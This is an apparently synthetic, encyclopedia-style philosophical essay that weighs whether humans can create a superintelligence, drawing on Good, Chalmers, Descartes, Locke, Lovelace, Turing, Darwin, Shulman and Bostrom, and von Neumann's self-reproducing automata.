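# Can a less intelligent species create a superintelligence?

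## The question and the argument

A superintelligence is a system far more capable than the most capable humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists have argued since at least the early 1960s over whether humans, or any other species, could create something so much more intelligent than themselves. One case against the possibility combines two arguments. The ability argument is that a less intelligent being cannot create a more intelligent one, or at least that beings with human-level intelligence cannot. The refraining argument is that any being intelligent enough to create a superintelligence would see reason not to, and so would not. If both are correct, nobody will ever build one, because every being will be either unable or unwilling to.

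The puzzle behind the ability argument is that most things people make lack abilities their makers have. Puppets cannot breathe, and statues cannot reproduce. In The Technium's *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly uses the term "up-creation" for the opposite case, in which a maker produces something greater than itself, and asks where the extra intelligence could come from. Someone raised a similar doubt with the physicist Stephen Hawking during a question-and-answer session on Reddit, according to Mental Floss' *10 Things We Learned From Stephen Hawking’s AMA*. Hawking replied that humans evolved to be smarter than their ape-like ancestors and that Einstein was smarter than his parents, according to CNN's *Stephen Hawking answers questions on Reddit AMA* (2015). These examples show that descendants can be smarter than their ancestors. They leave open whether a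 maker can produce something smarter on purpose, since no ape set out to make a human and Einstein's parents did not design his brain.

### Intelligence and creation

Caltech's *Will Machines Become More Intelligent Than Humans?* gives a common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments. It is far from clear that this is a single ability, or that anyone can rank a person, a chimpanzee and a computer program by it. A pocket calculator is already better at arithmetic than its makers, so the ability argument would be false if skill at a single task counted as intelligence. Its supporters must therefore mean something more general.

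The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), first assumes that intelligence can be measured and that a system's score depends only on its behaviour. He then restates his argument without this assumption, replacing intelligence with a capacity G that people can compare between systems and that helps a system build further systems. Programming ability is one candidate. A second capacity, H, stands for whatever people ultimately care about, such as skill at some kind of reasoning. The argument then requires only that large enough gains in G bring gains in H. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objects that any measure humans devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answers that such a measure would still capture something humans care about. That seems right, and it is enough to make the question worth asking.

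"Creation" can mean either designing something or setting up a process that finds a design. An engineer who writes an AI program line by line is designing it, choosing each part and knowing what it does. In machine learning and artificial evolution, the engineer supplies a procedure for learning or selection, and the procedure finds the design. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby (1956) had this second kind of creation in mind when he proposed an amplifier for intelligence. Ashby thought that intelligence was basically selection, picking the right item out of a set, and that a little human selection could govern a great deal more selection, just as a little power at the controls of a steam engine governs the much larger power that the fuel releases.

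Both activities should count as creation if somebody starts them deliberately. Chalmers similarly reserves the word for something more direct than blind evolution. This definition matters because the ability argument is much easier to defend for a maker who has to draw up the whole design.

### Good's reasoning and its starting point

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument for the other side in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any human could. That machine could design a still better one, and repeating the process would lead to machines far above the human level. Good called this an "intelligence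 explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The argument starts from a machine that already exists, and Good assumed that humans could build it. He based this more on cost than on insight. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) took the main problem to be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would then probably produce the latent intelligence of a baby, and a small percentage more would produce that of a baby Newton. Humans could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. In his 1965 paper, Good similarly estimated that if a machine of ordinary human attainments is possible, doubling the cost would fairly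 probably yield an ultraintelligent one. He did say that designers needed to understand more about the brain or about thought, but he expected a vast artificial neural network, learning by reward and correction much as a child does, to develop much of what its designers had not worked out in detail.

Good was not certain of any of this. In the 1962 essay he called it "odds on" that machine intelligence has no ceiling, and he added that any ceiling might last only until specially bred human geniuses worked on the problem. In that case, present-day humans would fall short but more intelligent ones would not, which is very close to the weaker form of the ability argument.

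Chalmers breaks the route to superintelligence into grades:

- AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human.
- AI+ is artificial intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, unless something stops intelligent systems from using their capacities. War could do that, as could a lack of will, which he calls a motivational defeater. Good's reasoning supports the step from AI+ to AI++. That step also needs what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems.

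Anyone who accepts the ability argument rejects an earlier step, that humans can create AI+. Chalmers calls this possibility "failure of takeoff", where minds above the human level are possible but humans are not in a position to create them. He thinks it is unlikely because humans have some prospect of copying a brain in a computer and then improving the copy.

### The ability argument

In Chalmers's notation, G(x) is the intelligence of a being x, and G′(x) is the intelligence of the most intelligent system that x can create. The conclusion of the ability argument, in its universal form, is that G′(x) ≤ G(x) for every x.

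1. A being can create a mind only by supplying, or by fully understanding, whatever makes that mind intelligent.
2. No being can supply more intelligence than it has, or fully understand a mind more intelligent than its own.
3. So no being can create a mind more intelligent than itself.

People who defend the conclusion tend to argue that a designer must understand what it designs. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander, one of the critics Chalmers answers, held that designing a system more intelligent than humans requires complete self-knowledge and a complete cognitive psychology. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) makes a related mathematical argument, which assumes that a designer knows the code of its design.

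The human form is more modest.

1. Creating a superintelligence takes at least a certain level of intelligence.
2. Humans are below that level.
3. So humans cannot create a superintelligence.

Kelly makes the case for taking this seriously. A frog cannot invent a mind greater than its own, and a chimpanzee probably cannot either. Humans assume that they can, "with much hubris and without any proof", when perhaps they can only imagine such a mind. Kelly called the evidence bleak when the best counterexample he could offer was a chess computer's 1997 win over Garry Kasparov, so that remark is now dated. But he is still right that being able to imagine a greater mind is no evidence of being able to build one.

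Building an artificial mind as intelligent as a human would not settle the question. John Storrs Hall points out in *Self-improving AI* (2007) that humans might create a mind at their own level, and that mind might create another at the same level, without either being capable of unlimited improvement. In the notation above, G′(x) = G(x) is consistent with the universal form.

The universal form, that no being can create its superior, has the odd consequence that only a being that is already superintelligent could create a superintelligence. The human form allows for makers that are more intelligent than people but less intelligent than what they make.

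Two related claims differ from both forms of the argument. Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* defends the view that nothing can ever exceed human-type intelligence. If so, nobody could build a superintelligence, whereas the ability argument allows that greater minds could exist and concerns only who could make them. Some AI researchers also speak of a "bootstrap fallacy", which Hall explains as the charge that no machine can improve itself without limit. That could be true even if a machine far surpassed its makers before it stopped improving.

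### The refraining argument

The refraining argument takes over where some being does have the ability.

1. Any being intelligent enough to create a superintelligence is intelligent enough to see that creating one would endanger what it cares about.
2. A being that sees this has more reason to refrain than to build.
3. A being that intelligent does what it has most reason to do.
4. So no being able to create a superintelligence will create one.

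These premises are about foresight, values and self-control, and a being could satisfy one without the others. The word "any" also means that the conclusion is false if a thousand groups are able to build a superintelligence and only 999 of them hold back.

The combined argument circulates informally and has no canonical text. A forum post, *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI*, quotes a version of the half about refraining in reply to the worry that China will build a superintelligence if the United States does not. The reply is that an uncontrolled superintelligence is equally bad whoever builds it, and that rivals who understood this would not build it either.

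The closest published version of the whole argument is about aliens. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Miller and Felton on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of other civilizations. They suggest that past civilizations may never have tried to create a friendly AI because they found evidence that doing so was "too difficult or too dangerous". This covers both the ability argument, which rests on difficulty, and the refraining argument, which rests on danger. But Miller and Felton raise the idea only as a possible counterargument and do not develop it.

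### Three thresholds

Whether the two halves fit together depends on how three levels of intelligence compare.

- The building threshold is the least intelligence with which a being, given its tools and knowledge, can create a superintelligence.
- The foresight threshold is the least intelligence at which a being sees the danger of creating one and refrains because of it.
- The safety threshold is the least intelligence at which a being can create a superintelligence that reliably shares its aims. Researchers use the word alignment for the task of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend.

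The safety threshold cannot be lower than the building threshold, because anyone who creates a safe superintelligence has created a superintelligence. The definitions don't determine where the foresight threshold lies, but the conclusion that "no one ever builds it" follows only if that threshold is no higher than the building threshold. If it is higher, beings whose intelligence falls between the two can build a superintelligence and will not refrain from doing so.

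On an invented scale of intelligence, suppose a being can build a superintelligence at 100, foresee the danger at 120 and make the result safe at 150. In a second case, it can foresee the danger at 100 but can't build until 120, and safety still requires 150.

| Score of the being | Build at 100, foresee at 120, make safe at 150 | Foresee at 100, build at 120, make safe at 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | Cannot build | Cannot build |
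| 110 | Can build and does not refrain | Would refrain, but cannot build anyway |
| 130 | Can build and refrains | Can build and refrains |
| 160 | Can build safely, and may do so | Can build safely, and may do so |

If building a superintelligence requires an intelligence of 100 and foreseeing the danger requires 120, a species that slowly grows more capable will be able to build one before it is cautious enough to refrain. The refraining argument does not apply to the species while it is between 100 and 120. If the numbers are swapped, this gap disappears, and every being from 120 to 150 is able to build a superintelligence but declines to.

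The bottom row is the same in both columns, and it makes the word "ever" hard to defend. The danger was the reason to refrain, and a being at 160 can remove it. To conclude "never" rather than "not yet", a defender of the argument has to add that no being will reach 150, or that beings above 150 would refrain for some other reason.

The order of the thresholds can also change over time, because what a being can build depends partly on its tools and knowledge. Suppose humans score 105, the building threshold is 130, and the foresight threshold is 120. If better computers and methods lower the building threshold to 100 while the foresight threshold stays at 120, humans are in the gap, able to build a superintelligence without having become more intelligent. Knowledge might lower the foresight threshold too, once somebody has worked out the danger and explained it to everyone else.

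The discussion so far measures building and foresight on one scale, which may make the refraining argument look stronger than it is. Chalmers notes that intelligence, depending on how it is measured, might correlate more closely with a capacity to calculate than with a capacity for wisdom. An engineer could then score 130 at designing machines and 90 at foreseeing their consequences. The order of the thresholds offers no reassurance about such a person, whose skill at building did not come with equal foresight.

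## Whether a maker can give what it lacks

The ability argument's first premise is that a being can create a mind only by supplying or fully understanding whatever makes that mind intelligent. This premise draws on an older idea, that nothing can give what it does not have. On his blog The Technium, Kelly asks of machines more intelligent than people, "Surely their smartness can't come from our relative dumbness, right?" Seventeenth-century philosophers defended this idea as a general principle about causes and used it to argue that God exists.

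### Descartes and Locke on causes

In the third of his *Meditations* (1641), René Descartes holds that a cause must have at least as much reality as its effect, so something more perfect "cannot be produced from what is less perfect". Heat, for example, can enter a cold object only from something at least as perfect as heat. Descartes then applies the principle to his idea of an infinite, supremely intelligent being. He argues that a finite mind like his could not have produced this idea, so such a being must exist and must have given it to him.

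Descartes's principle probably does not rule out a human making a superintelligence. It would if greater intelligence were greater perfection, but his scale of reality has few steps: an infinite substance has more reality than a finite one, and a finite substance has more than its properties. A superintelligent machine and its human maker are both finite, so they are on the same step. Descartes also says that his own knowledge is gradually increasing, and he sees no paradox in that. He denies only that such growth could ever reach the infinite, and a superintelligence would not need infinite knowledge.

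The principle is also hard to test. Descartes allows a cause to contain its effect either "formally", by having the same feature, or "eminently", by having something higher that can bring the feature about. When two cold sticks become hot from being rubbed together, a defender of the principle can say that the motion contained the heat eminently. An optimist about AI can equally say that engineers, with their computers and data, contain a superintelligence eminently. Unless there is an independent way to tell what a cause contains, we can't use the principle to rule anything out in advance.

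In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke argues that something must have existed forever, because nothing comes from nothing, and that it must be able to think. He finds it inconceivable that "bare incogitative Matter should produce a thinking intelligent Being", in a passage that Dennett (1995) quotes at length in *Evolution as Algorithm*. In his view, particles of matter only "knock, impel, and resist one another", whatever their size or shape, and putting unthinking particles together only rearranges them. Locke concludes that the first being must have every perfection that will ever exist, since it cannot "give to another any perfection that it hath not".

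The weak point in Locke's argument is the claim about arrangement. The right arrangement of transistors in a calculator can add, even though no single transistor can. Locke would presumably answer that a calculator's adding is only more motion, and that thought is something else. That may be a good reply if "thought" means conscious experience, but it is a poor one if the question is whether a machine can solve problems better than its makers, because that depends on what the machine does.

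Locke argues that a mind must have come first, but elsewhere in the *Essay* he allows that God might have given matter the power to think. His argument therefore does not rule out a thinking machine whose history includes a mind.

### Lovelace's engine and Turing's reply

Ada Lovelace gave the idea its best-known form for computers. In her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, the general-purpose mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, she wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* pairs her remark with one from 1887 by the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who went further. He wrote that every reasoning machine is "destitute of all originality, of all initiative", and cannot find its own problems.

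The mathematician Alan Turing answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He suggested that people can order a computer to be original by programming it to give answers they cannot predict. He reported that machines often surprised him because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. He thought the objection appealed to people who wrongly assumed that a mind which knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. He also doubted that human originality was so different, since a person's original work might have grown out of what teachers taught them.

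Turing pointed out that someone can know every rule in a program and still have no idea what the consequences will be. In the same way, someone can know the rules of chess without knowing the best opening move. This is a stronger argument than surprise alone, which does not prove much because dice are surprising too.

Lovelace's sentence can be true even of a machine that outperforms its programmers at everything. It limits the machine to orders that people know how to give, but puts little limit on how good the results can be. People know how to order a machine to try a million possibilities and keep the best, or to correct itself after each mistake. By following such an order exactly, the machine may find something that the person who gave the order could never have found. Kelly points out that the programmers of a champion chess computer were not chess masters themselves.

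### If every mind needs a greater maker

Suppose every mind needs a maker at least as intelligent as itself. Then human minds had such a maker, that maker had one too, and so on. The series either never ends or ends in a mind that nobody made. If each maker must be more intelligent than what it makes, intelligence also increases with each step back.

Descartes and Locke end the series with God. Kelly describes a broader family of views, held by supporters of intelligent design and many mystics, in which lesser things never really create greater ones. On these views, cells that give rise to consciousness are only channels for a still greater intelligence behind them. Kelly says this view "is not going to help us program artificial intelligences".

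If a supreme mind can produce a genius through two ordinary parents who design nothing, it could presumably produce a superintelligence through engineers, so appealing to such a mind does not help the ability argument either. Turing gave much the same reply to a theological objection, writing that people who built thinking machines would no more usurp God's power to create souls than parents do by having children.

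David Hume questions whether the series of designers should begin at all. In his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), the character Cleanthes argues that the world resembles a machine, so a mind like a human one but much greater must have designed it. Philo, the sceptic, replies that a mind able to plan a world must itself be highly ordered. If order always needs a designer, so does that mind. But if a mind can be orderly without a designer, perhaps the material world can be too, and there was no reason to infer a designer for it.

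Philo adds examples from ordinary experience. A tree passes its organization on to the trees that grow from its seeds without knowing anything about that organization. A dull carpenter can build a ship so fine that someone admiring it may imagine a brilliant builder. He copies a craft that others improved over centuries of trial and error, so the ship contains more good ideas than he ever had.

What Philo lacked was a convincing account of how the first trees became so well organized. Charles Darwin published one in 1859.

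### Evolution as the counterexample

Offspring differ slightly from their parents, partly because of errors in copying genes. Some of these differences help an animal survive and breed in its surroundings, and its offspring inherit them. The animal's parents didn't need to have the improvement or know about it. Over hundreds of millions of years, this process led from very simple nervous systems to human brains.

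Kelly accepts that evolution created something greater than itself, but he thinks people can say only how this happens, not why, and that the extra ability seems to come from nothing. That isn't quite right, because in each generation the environment removes many of the variants that work badly, so the genes that remain come to reflect what works there. No ancestor had this information. Explaining how this happens leaves a mystery only for someone who already thinks that intelligence has to pass from maker to product.

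One of Darwin's Victorian critics saw that the theory of evolution conflicted with the old principle. He complained that it allowed a flawless machine to come into being although nobody knows how to build one. He called this a "strange inversion of reasoning" that put "Absolute Ignorance" in the place of "Absolute Wisdom". In *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), Dennett names the critic as MacKenzie and dates the complaint to 1868. The critic was probably Robert Mackenzie Beverley, whose book *The Darwinian theory of the transmutation of species* was published anonymously in 1867.

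Dennett thinks the critic described the theory perfectly and was wrong only to find it absurd. He pairs it with a second inversion, which he credits to Turing. Before electronic machines, "computers" were people, many of them women with mathematics degrees, who did calculations for scientists and engineers. They understood arithmetic, but Turing showed that they did not need to, because a machine that only reads symbols and follows simple rules can do arithmetic perfectly.

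Dennett calls this "competence without comprehension". A cuckoo chick gets more food by pushing the other eggs out of the nest, without understanding why this works. A caddis fly larva builds a sieve to catch food from water, and the sieve's features make sense for the same reasons as a lobster trap's. People who make lobster traps can usually state those reasons, but neither the larva nor any designer had them in mind for the sieve.

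Dennett thinks that comprehension is real but comes in degrees, and that enough competence, put together in the right way, amounts to it. The cells of a human brain contain trillions of protein machines that understand nothing, yet the person understands a good deal.

Toolmaking provides an example outside biology. Dennett asks where a straightedge comes from. If making one always required an existing straightedge, there would be another regress. Toolmakers can make plates flatter than anything they started with by grinding three rough plates against one another in alternating pairs. Two plates can fit together if one is hollow and the other bulges, but three can all fit one another only if all are flat.

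Dennett credits Darwin with "the complete destruction of Locke's argument". This seems right for intelligence in the sense of solving problems, but it is more contentious for conscious experience. Dennett himself names philosophers, including Thomas Nagel and Alvin Plantinga, who doubt that natural selection can explain the human mind. Their doubts are important to the question of machine consciousness, but they give little support to the claim that a machine cannot outthink its makers.

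### From evolution to engineers

Evolution refutes the general principle that intelligence can come only from equal or greater intelligence. It does not by itself refute the ability argument, because the universal form of that argument is about beings that create minds, and evolution is not a being. Chalmers also does not count blind evolution as creation. A defender of the argument can therefore accept evolution by natural selection and still hold that no maker could deliberately create an intelligence greater than its own.

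According to the ability argument's first premise, the only way to make a mind is to supply or understand its intelligence. Evolution is another way. If a being could deliberately set up a similar process, choosing which traits to select for and relying on variation to produce them, it would count as the creator and the premise would be false. Animal breeders did something like this for thousands of years without knowing about genes. The question is then whether people can take such a process, or a better one, far enough to create a superintelligence.

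Chalmers argues that they can:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then humans can produce AI before long.
3. So, unless something stops them, there will be AI.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries. His second premise rests on the idea that evolution worked without intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should be able to do the same work much faster. He notes that someone could object that evolution had supernatural help, needed a history too complex for anyone to reproduce, or was extremely lucky. To make these doubts explicit, he adds the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. Anyone who believes in divine help or extraordinary luck then has to deny the first premise, while the second becomes more plausible.

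The conclusion covers only AI at about the human level, but the ability argument concerns AI above that level. To extend the conclusion, Chalmers introduces the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Having children is not obviously such a method, because people can't easily improve it to produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain isn't one either, since a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original. Artificial evolution and machine learning probably are, because engineers can improve the procedure and run it for longer. Human ability to create intelligence could still stop at exactly the human level, but that would be a strange coincidence.

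### What it would cost to repeat evolution

The second premise has a large practical problem. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years and acted on animals across an entire planet. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) estimates what it would take to match this on computers.

They assume that testing an artificial creature's intelligence means simulating its brain, so they count neurons. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. Giving each one the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, and multiplying by ten to allow for all other animals, makes 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating that many through a billion years of evolution within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ calculations per second, depending on how detailed the model of each neuron is. (Their inputs seem to give a lower end nearer 10³⁴, which would make the task harder.) The fastest supercomputer of the time could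 do 10¹⁶. Another century of growth at the usual rate, a factor of ten every 6.7 years, would not have closed the gap.

Engineers would not have to repeat all of evolution. Much of it had nothing to do with intelligence, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. Evolution often selected against intelligence, because large brains use a lot of energy and take a long time to mature. It also kept producing mutations that had always been fatal. A programmer could avoid all this, and could give the simulated creatures a graded series of intelligence tests in place of a natural environment. Shulman and Bostrom think this could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and see no good way to tell which. They doubt that the reduction would be large enough for simulating evolution to work.

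A looser version of the argument is that blind evolution found human intelligence, so the problem cannot be extremely hard, and engineers will find their own solution. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the situation to flight, which birds, bats and insects showed to be possible long before people managed it. Engineers did not have to repeat the evolution of birds to build aircraft. AI researchers have not had to repeat the evolution of intelligence either, and have made most of their progress using gradient descent, a much more direct way of searching for a good design.

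But the looser version depends on the premise that what was not too hard for evolution is not too hard for human engineers. Shulman and Bostrom point out that support for this premise has to come from somewhere other than evolution. A defender of the human form of the ability argument denies exactly this premise. Evolution shows that a superior mind can appear without another superior mind to create it, but it doesn't show how good human engineers are.

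### The problem of luck

Both versions also assume that human intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom explain why the existence of humans does not prove this.

"How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?" compares two possibilities. In the first, called Non-hard Intelligence, small improvements lead smoothly from simple nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life eventually produce intelligent life. In the second, Hard Intelligence, only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life does. Either way, everyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did. This is an observation selection effect, because observers can only see conditions that allow them to exist. It resembles judging how easy a lottery is to win by interviewing only the winners.

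The effect does not save the principle that a maker cannot give what it lacks, because a single counterexample refutes that principle, however lucky it was. If intelligence arose without a greater mind on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, then a greater mind is not required. But the effect could undermine the further inference that human engineers can create intelligence too. If evolution succeeded only through astronomical luck, its success is not evidence that the problem is easy enough for people to solve.

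How serious the threat is depends on how people should reason about their own existence, and philosophers disagree about that. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two main approaches with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin, creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, and puts each person in a numbered room. One of them learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms and has to judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

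Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, she should reason as if she were randomly selected from all the observers who exist. She was certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, and had a 1 in 100 chance of being there if it landed tails. The probability of heads is therefore 1/(1 + 0.01), or 100/101.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption, she should also favour possibilities in which more observers exist, other things equal. Tails would create a hundred times as many people, so before she sees her room number she should think tails a hundred times as likely as heads. Seeing the number then raises the odds of heads by the same factor, so she ends up at even odds.

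The second approach removes the worry about luck. Non-hard Intelligence would produce 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like humans, so its odds against Hard Intelligence rise by that factor. Someone who thought on other evidence that Hard Intelligence was a trillion trillion times as probable should still consider it very unlikely. Many people will find this argument too easy, since it draws a sweeping conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence. The same reasoning also implies that anyone who gives any chance to an infinite universe full of similar observers must be certain that it exists.

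With self-sampling alone, the mere fact that humans evolved is not evidence either way. Other facts about the history of life are still evidence if observers could have existed without them.

Complex behaviour evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from the human one about 300 million years ago, make tools, and one named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Humans would find intelligence in their own lineage however unlikely it was to evolve, but they could have existed without intelligent crows. Evolving a brain like a crow's from a primitive nervous system was therefore probably not extremely hard.

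This evidence is limited because all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestors, and the evolution of neurons may have been the unlikely step. A crow's brain might also work in a way that could never lead to human-level thought, much as a chess program is useless for most other tasks. No other living species has reached the human level, but that may be because humans drove their closest rivals extinct.

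The timing of evolution is a second kind of evidence, and at first it seems to support the opposite conclusion. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that the typical time intelligence takes to evolve could be almost anything, so it would match a planet's habitable lifetime only by coincidence. If it were much shorter, intelligence should have appeared on Earth long ago. Intelligence appeared late, so the typical time is probably much longer than the planet's habitable lifetime, and humans were lucky to evolve at all.

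The same facts are consistent with evolution having needed a handful of lucky steps to produce human intelligence, but not hundreds. A step is hard if it would normally take longer than the whole period in which Earth can support life. The chance of completing *n* such steps in sequence within a time *t* is proportional to *tⁿ*. Earth will probably be habitable for about 5.5 billion years, with roughly 1.1 billion left, so humans arrived when 80 percent of the time had passed. Among planets where intelligence evolves at all, the share where it evolves that early is 0.8ⁿ. For seven hard steps, that is 21 percent, the figure the economist Robin Hanson reached with a model of this kind. For a hundred, it is about two in ten billion.

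On planets where all the hard steps happen, they also tend to be spread evenly over the time available. Hanson compares them to locks that a burglar must pick within an hour. For burglars who succeed, a lock that would normally take a million years takes about as long as one that would normally take ten hours. Two hard steps close together would therefore be surprising, so Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor.

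Shulman and Bostrom conclude that self-sampling gives the evolutionary argument moderate support at best, and that the evidence is still consistent with intelligence being very hard to evolve. The steps that could still have required extreme luck are mostly early ones, the origins of life, of complex cells and of neurons, and engineers who start with working computers may be able to skip many of those problems. But a single hard step could also lie between apes and people, and if it does, engineers would need the skill to find something that evolution found only by luck.

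## How much intelligence it takes to begin

The evidence from evolution doesn't refute the human form of the ability argument, because the claim is only that humans can't create minds better than their own, not that no being can.

Kelly suggests on The Technium that creating a superior mind requires "a certain threshold density of mind", which frogs and probably chimpanzees lack. Humans may also fall short, perhaps because they lack some special mental ingredient. Or human minds may collectively have already crossed the threshold, above which each mind can create a better one, without end.

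Frogs and chimpanzees can't write programs, so their failure to create a superintelligence shows only that the intelligence needed to begin is greater than theirs. It could be just above a chimpanzee's or far above any human's.

### Von Neumann's threshold

The mathematician John von Neumann described a similar threshold in 1949, in lectures published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He asked what happens to "complication" when machines build other machines. By "complication" he meant how involved a thing's purposeful operations are, or its "potentiality to do things".

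Von Neumann noticed that two opposite claims about complication both seem obvious. One is that a machine must be more complicated than anything it builds. A machine tool is more complicated than the things people make with it, and a machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of the other machine as well as rules for assembling it. The other claim is that complication can increase from one generation to the next, since living things started as very simple organisms and have had more complicated descendants.

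Von Neumann concluded that a machine can build only simpler machines unless it has more than a certain number of parts. Above that threshold, it can build machines as complicated as itself or more so, and the process can become "explosive". He guessed that a machine made from one or two dozen kinds of simple part would need millions of parts to reach the threshold, but he had no good estimate.

To show that complication need not fall, he imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of parts, such as rigid rods, artificial muscles and switches. It has three components and carries a tape:

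- The constructor, A, reads a tape that describes a machine and builds that machine, using up the tape.
- The copier, B, turns any tape into two copies of it.
- The controller, C, runs the other two in the right order.

φ(X) is the tape that describes a machine X. The controller first has the copier make two copies of φ(X). It then has the constructor build X by following one copy. Finally, it attaches the other copy to X and releases them as a new machine with its own tape, X + φ(X). If X is A + B + C, then (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) has produced another (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C), so the machine has reproduced itself.

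The copier removes the apparent need for a parent to be more complicated than its offspring. Von Neumann's tape describes only A, B and C, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. If the tape also had to describe itself, that description would have to contain another, and so on. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* (Rocha, 2025) explains that living cells do much the same as von Neumann's machine. They decode DNA to make proteins, and they separately copy it for their offspring. Von Neumann proposed his scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

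So far each machine only equals its parent. To do better, von Neumann adds a fourth component, D, which can be any device. If A + B + C has a tape describing A + B + C + D, it will build A + B + C + D, even though it has no D itself.

The same thing can happen by accident. Suppose the parent has a D with ten parts, and a random change to its tape turns the description of D into a description of an eleven-part device, D′. The parent is now (A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D′), and it builds (A + B + C + D′) + φ(A + B + C + D′). The offspring has one more part than its parent and passes the extra part on to its own offspring. Most random changes do harm. For instance, if the change affects the description of A, B or C, the offspring will be sterile.

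Von Neumann's machine shows that a builder can be simpler than what it builds, but it doesn't show how a being could find the design for a mind better than its own. In evolution, random changes produce many tapes, and natural selection removes most of the bad ones. In engineering, somebody has to work out what D′ should be or set up a process that finds it.

### Generation rank

Von Neumann never defined complication exactly or calculated the threshold. Nobody else published a value for it in the next 60 years, according to *On the Seeding of Self-Reproducing Systems* (Menezes and Kabamba, 2008). *The von Neumann threshold of self-reproducing systems* (Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy, 2011) approaches the problem through a machine's "generation rank", which is easier to define.

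A machine has rank 0 if it makes no machines. It has rank 1 if the best it can make is a machine of rank 0, rank 2 if the best it can make is a machine of rank 1, and so on. A machine whose line of descendants can continue forever has full rank.

Suppose a workshop contains four machines. R makes only scrap, Q makes R, P makes Q, and S makes copies of S. Then R, Q and P have ranks 0, 1 and 2, and S has full rank, which in this workshop is 3. P's descendants decline in rank until the line ends with R. Only S can make a machine that ranks as high as itself, so the threshold is 3.

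By this measure, no machine can, by definition, make one that ranks above it, because a machine's rank already takes into account everything its offspring could make.

Kabamba and colleagues also simulated a robot arm that assembles copies of itself. Small errors in placing the parts grew with each generation until reproduction failed. Feedback that let each arm sense and correct its errors was enough for it to reach the threshold for sustained reproduction.

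Complication and rank are both different from intelligence. Bacteria have full rank, since they can reproduce indefinitely, but they can't design anything. A chess program can beat every human player without being able to make another program. Kelly's frog is above von Neumann's threshold, because frogs make more frogs, but surely below the building threshold.

The comparison is still useful because it shows how a small difference between two makers can mean that one's products always get worse while the other's can improve. If intelligence works in a similar way, we can infer little from the failures of animals below the threshold about what a species slightly above it could do.

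### Failure of takeoff

Chalmers distinguishes a "failure of takeoff", in which humans are below the threshold, from two other obstacles. There might be no minds far above the human level to create, or each gain in intelligence might bring a smaller gain in the next generation.

Chalmers sees at least an initial case that humans are past the threshold in some capacities, such as programming, partly because of the prospect of copying a brain and improving the copy. This is not the proof that Kelly finds missing. But the lack of a proof that humans will succeed is not a reason to think they will fail, which is what the human form of the ability argument requires.

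Chalmers points out that it may be enough to start with a system much less intelligent than a human if it can improve itself or design better systems, although he admits that humans are the clearest example of anything with that ability. People might also raise their own intelligence with drugs, surgery, genetic changes, brain implants or better education, which might put them above the threshold if unenhanced humans are slightly below it.

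Anyone who argues that humans are not intelligent enough to create a superintelligence also has to say which humans they mean. Chalmers remarks that a relatively small difference in design ability seems to separate Turing, who designed a computer, from an average person, who designs nothing of importance. They therefore have to show that even the most gifted people, alone or in groups, are not intelligent enough.

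### Where humans are on the scale

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s*. In his view, they filled this role because they got there first, not because they were especially well suited to it.

Civilization develops much faster than brains evolve. Suppose that starting a civilization takes a score of 100 on some scale of intelligence, and that evolution raises a species' average by one point every 20,000 years. People went from the first farms to computers in about 12,000 years. If the species starts farming as soon as it reaches 100, it will have computers before it reaches 101. Its members will be only just intelligent enough for the civilization they live in.

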